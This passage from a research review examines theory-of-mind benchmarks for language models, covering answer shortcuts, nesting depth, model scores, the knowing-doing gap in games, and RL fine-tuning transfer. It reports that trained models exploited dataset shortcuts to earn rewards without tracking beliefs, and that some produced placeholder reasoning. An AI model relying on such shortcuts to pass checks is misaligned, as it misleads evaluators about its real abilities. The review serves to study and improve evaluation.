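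Some of the other rules are less serious problems. In ToMi, naming the final container answers every question containing "really" or "now", and naming the first container answers 98% of questions about the beginning. But these are control questions about facts, and the rules are legitimate ways to answer them, so the answers should not be counted as evidence of theory of mind. In FANToM, when one option says that the text does not provide the information, choosing the other is always correct, but this rule also applies to factual questions. A more serious problem is that answering "yes" whenever a person's name appears in the relevant part of the conversation gets 85% of yes/no questions about knowledge right.

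Zhong and colleagues found that questions reducible to tracking were especially prone to shortcuts, while questions about intentions were much less so. This is partly expected because a short program can also answer a tracking question legitimately. A rule is a shortcut only if it is highly accurate and skips something the question was supposed to test. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered shortcuts may remain in the datasets that passed. They consider the failed datasets acceptable for evaluation but harmful for training.

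A scoring method, like a shortcut, can give a high score to a system that doesn't track beliefs. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) describes a rule that copies the true state of the world into every person's beliefs. In one group of cases, the rule got 98.5% of individual entries right because most beliefs were true, but it got none of the outdated beliefs right.

### One story from Hi-ToM

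The audit's most striking result was for Hi-ToM. Zhong and colleagues report that a solver can answer 95% of its questions correctly, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones, just by naming where the object was when the first character mentioned in the question left.

The story about the pear shows how this can work if it ends before Aiden's false claim. The question is where Emma thinks Charlotte thinks Benjamin thinks Aiden thinks the pear is. Emma put the pear in the suitcase while the other three watched, then immediately left, before any of them. She learns nothing more in this shortened story, so as far as she knows, they all think the pear is in the suitcase and think the others think so too. The question has four layers, but the answer to each is the pear's location when Emma left.

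Reversing the names gives the question "Where does Aiden think Benjamin thinks Charlotte thinks Emma thinks the pear is?" Aiden, Benjamin and Charlotte all saw Emma leave while the pear was in the suitcase, so the answer is again "suitcase". The rule wrongly gives "crate", because the pear was there when Aiden left.

A better rule is to give the object's location at the time the *first of the named characters* leaves. Until then, all of them can see the object and each other. Afterwards, at least one of them cannot. The rule always works in stories like this shortened one. It also explains why deeper questions can be easier, since the more people a question names, the more likely it is that one of them left early.

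| Order of question | Share of possible questions about the pear with the answer "suitcase" |
|---|---|
| First | 60% |
| Second | 90% |
| Third | 100% |
| Fourth | 100% |

These figures exclude Aiden's claim and assume that each question names different characters. A model with no concept of belief could answer every third- and fourth-order question about the shortened story correctly by always giving the same word.

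The 99% figure is hard to reconcile with the published dataset. You et al. found that, in stories without claims, the right answer to a fourth-order question matches either the answer to a shallower version of the question or the object's final location 89% of the time. A rule that always names the outermost character's own belief could score at most 89% on these stories, because that belief is one of the shallower answers. Zhong et al. may have used other stories, or coded a rule closer to the one about the first character to leave. Their main point still holds, because a rule with no nested reasoning does solve these stories.

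Hi-ToM's answer key is also inconsistent. Each question appears twice, once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt for a direct answer. You et al. found that the two copies have different official answers for 138 of the 600 questions. If both copies count, a system that gives the same answer to both can score at most 88.5% overall and 77% on fourth-order questions.

### How deep the questions really go

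You and colleagues propose measuring a question's depth by the events in the story. They follow the question's chain of names one step at a time and find the latest event that settles each belief. The number of distinct events is the question's effective order.

Without Aiden's claim, the two questions about the pear story have different effective orders. For the question that starts with Emma, all four layers depend on her moving the pear to the suitcase, so the effective order is one. For the reversed question, Aiden's own belief depends on his moving the pear to the crate, while the three deeper layers depend on Emma's move, so the effective order is two. If Benjamin and Charlotte had each moved the pear before leaving, the reversed question would depend on four different events.

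By this measure, only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions have an effective order of four. In ToMi, 36.2% of second-order questions have an effective order of two, compared with 6.6% of second-order location questions in ExploreToM. ExploreToM's search found stories that were hard for language models, but nested beliefs were rarely the reason those questions were hard.

The measure also changes how to interpret an earlier result. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) reported that GPT-4 matched adults on statements up to the sixth order, counting the reader and every verb about a mental state. You et al. found that none of these statements had an effective order above three. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three nested beliefs, the story had already spelled out the nested mental state.

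However, a high effective order does not guarantee that a question requires nested reasoning. Even if every character in the shortened story had moved the pear, the rule about the first character to leave would still give the right answer. You et al. accept that their measure describes the information in a story, not the computation a reader performs. Their benchmark, HopToM, therefore includes stories with secret observation, deception, misunderstandings and late arrivals, where simple rules about leaving a room are less useful.

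### How the newest models score

In 2023, GPT-4 had the best score on FANToM's strict "All" measure, at 12.3%. In a June 2026 retest, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The retest covered 174 of the 870 question sets and used a small language model for grading, so its results aren't exactly comparable with the originals.

People scored 87.5%. Yi and colleagues describe this as an average over individual questions, but it is more likely the strict score. Kim and colleagues tested people on 32 sets, and 28 out of 32 is 87.5%. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because they did not have to answer the yes/no questions and so had fewer chances to lose credit for a set.

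The newer models did much better at choosing between two descriptions of a belief than at listing everyone who knew something. In some errors, a model missed that a person had joined late. In others, it was too cautious and left out someone who had plainly heard the information. A few test items are doubtful. In one conversation, Elena hears a story, and a speaker later greets Nina as "Elena". The official answer is that he thinks Nina doesn't know the story, but he may well have mistaken her for Elena and so think she does.

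In HopToM, You et al. tested four models in September 2026 on 1,000 questions whose effective order equals their stated order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models responded in their own words without extended reasoning.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
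| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

The slight rise at the fifth order for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 may be due to another positional cue. The answers to these questions tend to come from early in the story, so choosing an early location will sometimes give the right answer.

These scores understate what the models can do. With extended reasoning, they averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order ones. You and colleagues also had the models write a structured record of who saw what and who knew about it, which a program then used to answer the questions. Combined with extended reasoning, this raised the averages to 83.2% and 85.8%. When people supplied correct records for 90 of the questions, the program got all 90 right, so the errors on those questions came from the models' records.

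When two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, got second-order questions wrong, they mostly gave the innermost character's own belief, the same error as most of the children Arslan and colleagues tested. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's were the right answer to a question with fewer levels of belief.

The effect of the answer format depended on the model. On the 900 questions about HopToM's prose stories, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0% when it answered in its own words, the lowest of the four models, and 92.4% when it chose from seven options, the highest. GPT-6 Sol's score rose only slightly with options, from 55.4% to 58.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. Options can help a model eliminate wrong answers, but they can also bias it towards a particular letter.

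On Hi-ToM, the same models score near the top of the scale. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-6 Sol scored 80.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 79.8%. With the structured records, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both reached 87.6%, just below the 88.5% maximum that the contradictory answer key allows if both copies count. Hi-ToM therefore no longer distinguishes well between strong systems.

There is no good human baseline for HopToM yet. Twenty people who were tested on three of its stories correctly answered 6.7% of the fourth-order questions and 11.7% of the fifth-order ones. But they could not reread the stories while answering, and they got only 58.3% of the first-order questions right, so their scores probably reflect memory as much as theory of mind.

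## Stating a belief correctly and acting on it

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is correctly stating or predicting what another agent believes or will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own actions well to another agent during an interaction. A benchmark question that asks where Sally will look for the marble tests only the literal kind. An agent playing a game against Sally has to make that prediction and then use it, for instance by hiding the marble somewhere else.

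*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* argues that most of these benchmarks are "broken" because they test only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do. That limitation matters less when testing people, because someone who expects an opponent to play rock will normally play paper. A language model may predict "rock" in response to one prompt and then choose its own move without using that prediction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

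### A partner who always makes the same move

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. They measured literal theory of mind by the percentage of the partner's moves a model predicted correctly. For functional theory of mind they used regret:

Regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and r\*ₜ is the reward from the best possible strategy against that partner. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays rock, the best strategy is to play paper every time, which earns 1 point a round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round. The paper also calculates the regret each model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own predictions.

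| Player | Moves predicted (%) | Regret per round if it had used its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-3 70B Instruct, step-by-step | 39.3 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

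LLaMA-2 70B predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played only about as well as random choice. The last two models played far better than they would have by acting on their own predictions. Riemer and colleagues found this puzzling, but a player can do well in this game without predicting anything, by repeating whatever has been winning. The simple program chooses its moves in much this way and makes its predictions from a separate count of past moves.

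Saxena and colleagues cite two criteria that François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020 for a valid test of theory of mind. The test must require test-takers to separate someone else's mental state from their own knowledge, and it must rule out simpler explanations of success, such as learned associations. The rock-paper-scissors game meets neither criterion, so passing it is little evidence of theory of mind, although failing it is strong evidence that a model adapts badly.

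### Prompting and tuning for adaptation

Riemer and colleagues tried many prompts on LLaMA-3 70B Instruct in three games, again with partners who never changed their move. In the coordination game, the players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. The table shows regret per round, and the games use different point scales.

| Prompt | Rock-paper-scissors | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
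|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.21 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
| Step-by-step with three worked examples | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Model's own prediction included | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| Partner's actual next move included | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Same, with an instruction to maximise points | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Simple learning program | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

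No prompt worked well in all three games. Even when given the partner's next move and the payoffs, the model did worse than a program that started with neither. Removing the payoffs from the last prompt reduced regret in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.77 to 0.24, so the model seems to have had trouble combining the payoffs with a long record of play. Regret also counts kindness as a mistake in that game, because cooperating with a partner who always cooperates earns 8 points and betraying them earns 10. The instruction to maximise points partly guarded against this problem.

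There is less evidence on tuning. At all three sizes of LLaMA-2, the versions tuned to follow instructions predicted the partner slightly worse and played slightly better than the untuned ones, but the differences in play were within the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, matched the simple program in rock-paper-scissors when the partner always played the same move. When the partner played whatever would have beaten the model's last move, it predicted only 39% of moves and its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the program. It did better than the program in the coordination game with a partner who copied its last move. Its reported regret against a similar partner in the prisoner's dilemma, 4.8 points a round, is probably an error, because even the worst possible play loses only about 3.

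Riemer and colleagues say that reinforcement learning "would easily solve" these games, though they did not try it on a language model. They point out that companies rarely retrain a model for each user, so a deployed model has to adapt from the conversation history. They also call for interactive benchmarks, and some now exist, such as *EnactToM* (2026), which tests functional theory of mind in embodied agents.

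### Good play without good forecasts

Functional tests have the opposite weakness to literal ones, because an agent can play well with a poor idea of what its opponent will do. *Beyond Successful Play* shows this with a hide-and-seek game in which two players simultaneously choose action 0 or 1. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's scores are the reverse.

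Let q be the probability that the hider chooses action 1. The seeker's expected payoff from choosing 1 is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and from choosing 0 it is 1 − 2q. Action 1 is therefore better whenever q is above 0.5, so forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 lead to the same move.

Suppose the true probability is 0.55. A seeker that forecasts 0.95 is off by 0.40 but still makes the right move, so the error doesn't lower its score. A seeker that forecasts 0.49 is off by only 0.06 but makes the wrong move, so it scores an average of 0.2 points less per round despite its more accurate forecast.

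To measure forecasts and beliefs directly, the researchers used six programs as opponents. Three followed simple rules, such as repeating a winning move and switching after a loss. The other three kept explicit Bayesian beliefs. ToM0 estimates how often the other player chooses each action, ToM1 models the other player as a ToM0 learner, and ToM2 allows for either a ToM0 or a ToM1 learner. The simulator records these programs' beliefs and their probability of choosing each action.

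The first training condition was supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 recorded decisions, each labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. Before training, the model averaged −13.5 points over 50 rounds against ToM2 as seeker and −14.4 as hider. After training, it averaged +2.3 as seeker and −1.2 as hider. Choosing by coin toss averages 0 against any opponent in this game, so the model had mostly learned not to be exploited.

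A version that also learned to write down a prediction before its move played better too, but its predictions were poor. On six recorded matches, training reduced the mean squared error between its predictions and the true probabilities from 0.168 to 0.131, but always answering 0.5 would have given an error of 0.052. Its reports of what the opponent believed were also less accurate than a constant 0.5.

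Reinforcement learning produced similar results. A Qwen2.5-7B model rewarded for correct predictions and replies scored +38.3 as seeker against the opponent that repeats winning moves, but only +1.0 against ToM2 and −8.6 against GPT-5.4. There was no matching test before the reinforcement learning, so these scores do not show how much it helped. In another run, which rewarded accurate probabilities, the model's stated forecast, best move and final move agreed with each other more than 99% of the time, but the forecasts were still worse than always predicting 0.5.

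### Forecasting an unidentified opponent

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the opponent's action probabilities. Each prompt included the match history and the opponent's specification, which gives its type, its settings, the variables it tracks and their starting values, but not its current beliefs or the rules for updating them. On 60 new matches, training reduced the error from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the 0.059 from always predicting 0.5.

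This accuracy depended on the specification. On another 60 matches, the error was more than four times as high when the model had to infer the kind of opponent from the history alone. Training for another 200 updates with the specification missing from half the examples reduced the problem but did not remove it.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Error with specification | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
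| Specification in every example | 0.0121 | 0.0518 |
| 200 more updates, specification in every example | 0.0092 | 0.0493 |
| 200 more updates, specification in half the examples | 0.0088 | 0.0337 |

The improvement in the last row came from forecasts for ToM1 and ToM2 opponents, while forecasts for ToM0 opponents got worse. Removing the specification also shortened the prompt, which could account for part of the difference. The test opponents were the same three types as in training, with the same settings, so this was a mild test of generalisation. The test also used recorded matches, and the researchers have not yet checked whether better forecasts lead to better play.

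### Giving GPT-5.4 the right beliefs

GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had the same difficulty. Without being told the opponent's type, it reported the opponent's beliefs less accurately than a constant guess of 0.5 would have. The histories did contain useful evidence, because a small predictor with the advantage of training on similar matches used them to forecast the opponent's moves much better than GPT-5.4 did (an error of 0.019 against 0.059).

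The researchers next replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of the opponent's belief with the correct one from the simulator. Over 54 decisions from six recorded matches, the share in which GPT-5.4 chose the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. Beliefs taken from other matches led to much worse choices than the correct ones, so the content of the belief mattered. When GPT-5.4 instead received the opponent's exact update rules, it could calculate the opponent's action probabilities almost perfectly across rounds.

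Using a correct belief takes little reasoning in this game. If a seeker expects GPT-5.4 to choose action 1, the seeker will probably choose 1 too, so GPT-5.4 should choose 0. But LLaMA-3 70B often failed to use even its partner's actual next move. GPT-5.4 mainly struggled to infer beliefs from behaviour, which inverse planning is designed to do. The comparison between the two models is only suggestive because they played different games with histories of different lengths.

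*Beyond Successful Play* concludes that better play is evidence of adaptation, and that stronger evidence of theory of mind would need games in which tracking beliefs and following simple rules lead to different moves.

### Planning what somebody else will believe

An agent can also act to change others' beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could give characters particular beliefs without talking to them, an ability called non-conversational planning theory of mind (NCP-ToM). One example has three goals: Olivia should believe that the laptop is in the break room, Olivia should be in the cafeteria, and the laptop should be in reception. A model can meet all three by putting Olivia and the laptop in the break room, sending her to the cafeteria, and then moving the laptop to reception.

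The tasks had up to three such sets of goals, with beliefs up to the second order, in five settings including a hospital and a wedding. Six models attempted 600 tasks. Forty people passed two practice tasks, then did 15 tasks each by dragging pictures around a screen. For comparison, each model also read a ready-made story that met the same goals, and passed only if it answered every question about the story correctly. The table shows the percentage of tasks each passed.

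| Player | Creating true beliefs | Creating false beliefs | Questions on false-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89 | 55 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 80 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 34 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86 | 0 | 7 |

The two Haiku models did as well as GPT-5 at creating true beliefs but almost never created a false one. Creating a true belief takes less planning because the agent only has to make sure a character sees what is happening. To create a false belief, the agent also has to keep the character from seeing something, without spoiling any of the other goals.

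Sonnet, Opus and Gemini answered questions much better than they acted, consistent with the knowing-doing gap. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but often on different tasks. It acted successfully on 82% of the tasks whose questions it passed and 73% of those whose questions it failed, so its answers hardly predicted its actions. One possible reason is that an agent can choose the simplest route to a goal, whereas the questions are about a story someone else wrote. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may also make the acting format easier for them.

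GPT-5's success rate also varied more between settings than people's did, even though the goals were the same. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on associations between words instead of a single general ability. With 120 tasks per setting, some of the variation could be chance. The tasks were also artificially simple, because the characters went wherever the model sent them and believed only what they had seen. GPT-5's success is therefore good evidence that it can plan with known rules about who sees what, but it did not have to work out how a particular person thinks.

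### The demand for a causal model

A model might create a false belief in someone because it has learned that people look in the wrong place when an object is moved without their seeing it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) would call this associative theory of mind, which maps cues about mental states to behaviour. Causal theory of mind instead treats mental states as causes of behaviour.

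In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that only a causal model counts as a theory of mind, because a theory of mind is supposed to be a theory. They set three requirements. The model must be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It must be abstract, working the same way in different domains. And it must be consistent, so that its predictions of actions from mental states agree with its inferences of mental states from actions.

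The first test describes a person in a room with a box nearby and a basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and the person has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container the person would open in all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents. Its answers agreed best with a model that includes beliefs, desires and walking distance, so it passed the test of coherence. The test was easy because "box" is the right answer in 85% of cases.

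The second test has the same structure in a different domain. A visitor to a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and the genres are action, romance or both. Every combination matches one in the fruit version, so a model using an abstract theory of mind should give matching answers. The correlations between GPT-4o's answers in the two versions were 0.48 for actions, 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires and 0.39 when it had to infer beliefs and desires together.

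The low correlations are not conclusive, because somebody with a single theory of mind might reasonably think waiting 85 minutes is a different kind of inconvenience from walking across a room. Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1 but did not report how people's answers would compare.

The consistency test avoids this problem by staying within one domain at a time. Muchovej and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's action predictions to calculate what it should infer from each action, then compared this with what it did infer. In a more lenient test, they gave GPT-4o its own inferred beliefs and desires and checked whether it predicted the original action. GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both domains.

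They tested only this one model, in its May 2024 version, so their expectation that other language models would do similarly is a guess. A theory could also meet their three requirements and still be inaccurate. For example, the theory that everybody always knows where everything is could be coherent, abstract and consistent, but it would fail every false-belief task.

### Is behaviour all that matters?

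Riemer and colleagues argue that theory of mind does not require an explicit model of other minds. In their view, a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, and how an agent solves it makes no practical difference. They point out that in reinforcement learning, methods without a model of the world can express the same behaviour as methods with one. An agent could also predict a person perfectly from a variable that always varies with the person's beliefs.

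This argument holds as long as the variable stays correlated with the belief. For example, the rule "people look where they last saw the object" gives the right answer in the standard Sally-Anne task. If Anne phones Sally and tells her the marble is now in the box, the rule fails, while an agent that tracks what Sally believes can take the call into account. A more complicated rule would cover phone calls too, so the point about what such methods can express still holds, but training on stories without phone calls would not necessarily produce that rule. Muchovej and colleagues value a causal model because it should give sensible answers far from the training data.

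The tests of abstractness and consistency also use only a model's answers, so someone who cares only about behaviour can accept them as tests of a wider range of behaviour. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it seems. The range needed depends on where the system will be used, and each standard supports different expectations.

| What a model has done | Where success should carry over | Where it may not |
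|---|---|---|
| Answered belief questions correctly | New questions of a similar kind | Choosing its own actions |
| Played well against some partners | Similar partners in the same game | Partners who call for a different strategy, or reports of what a partner believes |
| Created chosen beliefs in characters | New goals under the same rules about who sees what | People who draw their own conclusions or refuse to cooperate |
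| Shown an accurate, abstract and consistent causal model | New domains, new kinds of question, and cases where familiar cues mislead | Domains whose basic facts it does not know |

Meeting these standards is no reason to expect a change in unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. Only meeting the last one predicts success on a new dataset whose stories work differently from those in training.

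## Whether training on theory-of-mind tasks transfers

Language models trained on belief questions nearly always get better at questions of the same kind. Researchers disagree about whether they get better at anything else. Much of the evidence comes from three studies of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Lu and colleagues found large gains that carried over to deeper questions and to a new dataset. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam found almost no transfer. Zhong and colleagues found that training on one dataset made models worse at another, but training on a different one made them somewhat better at two others.

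All three used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on models of at most 7 billion parameters.

| | Lu and colleagues | Sarangi and Salam | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B |
| Training questions | 2,000 in the style of Hi-ToM, 1,200 from ExploreToM | 900 each from Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, in seven combinations | 2,800 from OpenToM; other datasets in separate runs |
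| Reward | 3 if right, −1 if wrong, −3 if badly formatted | 0.1 for the format, 1 more for the right answer | 1 for the format, 1 more for the right answer |
| Algorithm | GRPO, 16 attempts per question | REINFORCE++, 8 attempts | GRPO, 8 attempts |
| Main unfamiliar tests | Fourth-order questions, ToMi | OpenToM, list questions from FANToM | ToMATO, ExploreToM, Hi-ToM |

GRPO compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same question, whereas REINFORCE++ compares it with the average for a whole batch of questions. A question that every attempt gets right can therefore still change the model under REINFORCE++.

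### Large gains on similar stories

Lu and colleagues left ExploreToM's yes/no questions out of their training data because "yes" is the right answer to 22% of all questions in the dataset and "no" to only 4%. In early runs, this imbalance kept models from learning to reason correctly. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before training, after reinforcement learning (RL) and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same 3,200 questions. The 7B-1M model is a version of the 7B that accepts much longer texts.

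| Model | Fourth-order, before | RL | SFT | ToMi, before | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| 1.5B | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| 3B | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 47.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 7B | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 |
| 7B-1M | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

After reinforcement learning, the 0.5B model scored higher than the 7B on fourth-order questions, which training did not include. Both methods also raised scores on ExploreToM stories that a language model had rewritten as natural prose, from 41–55% to 70–78%.

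Supervised fine-tuning did at least as well as reinforcement learning in seven of the table's ten comparisons, but it made the models much worse at mathematics. It needed little data. Trained on 800 questions, the 7B model still reached 88.8% on fourth-order questions and 76.9% on ToMi. More data did not always help. The 7B-1M model scored 86.3% on fourth-order questions after 800 examples, 64.7% after 1,600 and 93.7% after 3,200.

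The fine-tuned models answered directly, so Lu and colleagues suspect that a model can solve these benchmarks without explicitly simulating anyone's beliefs, perhaps by using patterns in the generated stories.

### Reasoning collapse

The models trained with reinforcement learning had to write out their reasoning before answering, but the reward depended only on the format and the answer. Lu and colleagues report "reasoning collapse" in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, which soon stopped producing useful reasoning. The 1.5B model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The 7B models' responses stayed about as long as before.

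In one fourth-order example, Ella sees a tomato in a red envelope and leaves before anyone moves it. The prompt showed the required format with the placeholder "reasoning process here". The 0.5B model copied the placeholder as its entire reasoning and then gave the right answer, the red envelope. The 7B-1M model went through who had left before each move and also answered correctly. In a ToMi story, Emily moves a pumpkin. The 3B model wrote that nobody had mentioned moving it, but still answered correctly.

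"Collapse" describes the two smallest models better than the 3B model. GPT-4.1 rated the coherence and factual accuracy of reasoning on fourth-order questions from 0 to 1. The 3B model's score rose from 0.42 to 0.60, even though its output got shorter. The 7B-1M model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.72, about level with GPT-4o's 0.73.

Lu and colleagues also gave the models' reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which answered only 30.5% of the fourth-order questions correctly without it. Its accuracy rose to 91.8% with the 7B-1M model's reasoning and 76.2% with the 3B model's. When they removed the concluding sentence from the reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 77.3% with the 7B-1M model's reasoning and 55.8% with the 3B model's. But removing that sentence does not always remove the answer. In the tomato example, the red envelope appears several times in the 7B-1M model's reasoning before the conclusion.

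Short reasoning did not clearly hurt transfer within this family of stories. The 3B model scored higher on ToMi than the ordinary 7B model. Stories and questions that work differently would better test what the models had learned.

### Seven training mixes and little transfer

Sarangi and Salam tested transfer by holding back OpenToM and FANToM's list questions from training. They trained on FANToM's two-option questions about false beliefs, and added questions about true beliefs and plain facts to make the model less likely to learn a shortcut. They used only the prose stories from ExploreToM and selected questions so that 70% required theory of mind.

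The table shows the percentage of correct answers reported in the 2025 preprint. An asterisk marks a test on a dataset that was in the training mix.

| Training mix | ExploreToM | FANToM, two options | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 60.5 | 20.5 | 40.6 | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| None, step-by-step | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | 82.9* | 59.9 | 45.8 |
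| FANToM | 54.4 | 91.5* | 41.7 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 85.1* | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM, FANToM | 59.5 | 93.0* | 71.7* | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Hi-ToM, ExploreToM | 83.2* | 24.0 | 81.2* | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| FANToM, ExploreToM | 79.0* | 91.0* | 42.5 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | 81.1* | 92.0* | 81.2* | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every training mix produced large gains on the datasets it included, up to 93% on FANToM. On OpenToM, all seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. Training on all three datasets was no better than training on one.

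Scores on some question types changed in ways the averages don't show. The model trained on FANToM alone rose from 79% to 90% on OpenToM's questions about where a character thinks an object is, but fell from 61.6% to 56.9% on questions about whether an object had become easier to reach. Even the 11-point rise could be luck, since there were 100 location questions and the table contains dozens of comparisons.

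The list questions are a more direct test because they concern the same conversations as the training questions. A model that had learned to track what Kailey missed while getting coffee should be able to say who knows the breed of Linda's dog, whatever the question format. The FANToM-trained model answered 91.5% of the two-option questions and 40.9% of the list questions correctly. Its list score was slightly lower than before training. List questions are harder, since one missing name makes the answer wrong, but that does not explain why the model improved so much on two-option questions and not at all on list questions.

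Sarangi and Salam also tracked accuracy during training. Scores on familiar datasets kept rising while scores on unfamiliar ones stayed flat, so stopping earlier would not have helped. *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026), the revised version of the study, reaches the same conclusion but reports some improvements on unfamiliar benchmarks. These appeared at unpredictable points in training and did not extend to other unfamiliar benchmarks, so a developer who chose the version of a model that did best on one new test would have little reason to expect it to do well on another.

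### Better at the fourth order than the first

Before training, the 7B model's accuracy on Hi-ToM fell as the nesting got deeper, as people's does. Oddly, after training on orders one to three, its accuracy rose with depth. To investigate, Sarangi and Salam trained more copies of the model on different orders, with 900 questions each.

| Orders in training | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
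| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Second only | 41.7 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| Third only | 43.3 | 59.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First and second | 75.8 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 62.5 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| First to fourth | 63.3 | 71.7 | 85.8 | 94.2 |

A model trained on first- to third-order theory-of-mind questions scored 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which it had not seen in training. Lu and colleagues had reported the same kind of result as successful generalisation to deeper reasoning, but *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* treats it as evidence that the model was exploiting the dataset.

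The row for fourth-order training supports the second interpretation. That model improved greatly on fourth-order questions, but its first-order accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.0%. This is negative transfer between two tasks that should share most of their reasoning, since working out what Emma thinks Charlotte thinks Benjamin thinks Aiden thinks requires the ability to work out what one person thinks. First-order accuracy may have fallen because the training data had no first-order questions, but a model using a step-by-step method would have practised the first-order step in every fourth-order question.

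A shortcut explains the pattern better. In Hi-ToM, a model can usually answer a deep question by giving the object's location at the time one of the named characters left early. If it applies that rule to a first-order question about a character who stayed to the end, it will often give a location the object was moved from long before. Including first-order questions in the training mix prevented most of the damage, presumably because one crude rule no longer earned the reward.

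Zhong and colleagues saw the same inversion in their own trial run on Hi-ToM, where the model scored over 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on first- and second-order ones. In the reasoning they published, the model works out where Jack thinks some beans are, then gives this as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks they are, without considering what Nathan or Emma saw.

### Training on ExploreToM

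Zhong and colleagues trained models on ExploreToM alone and tested them on Hi-ToM. They compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning in which the model gives only its answer.

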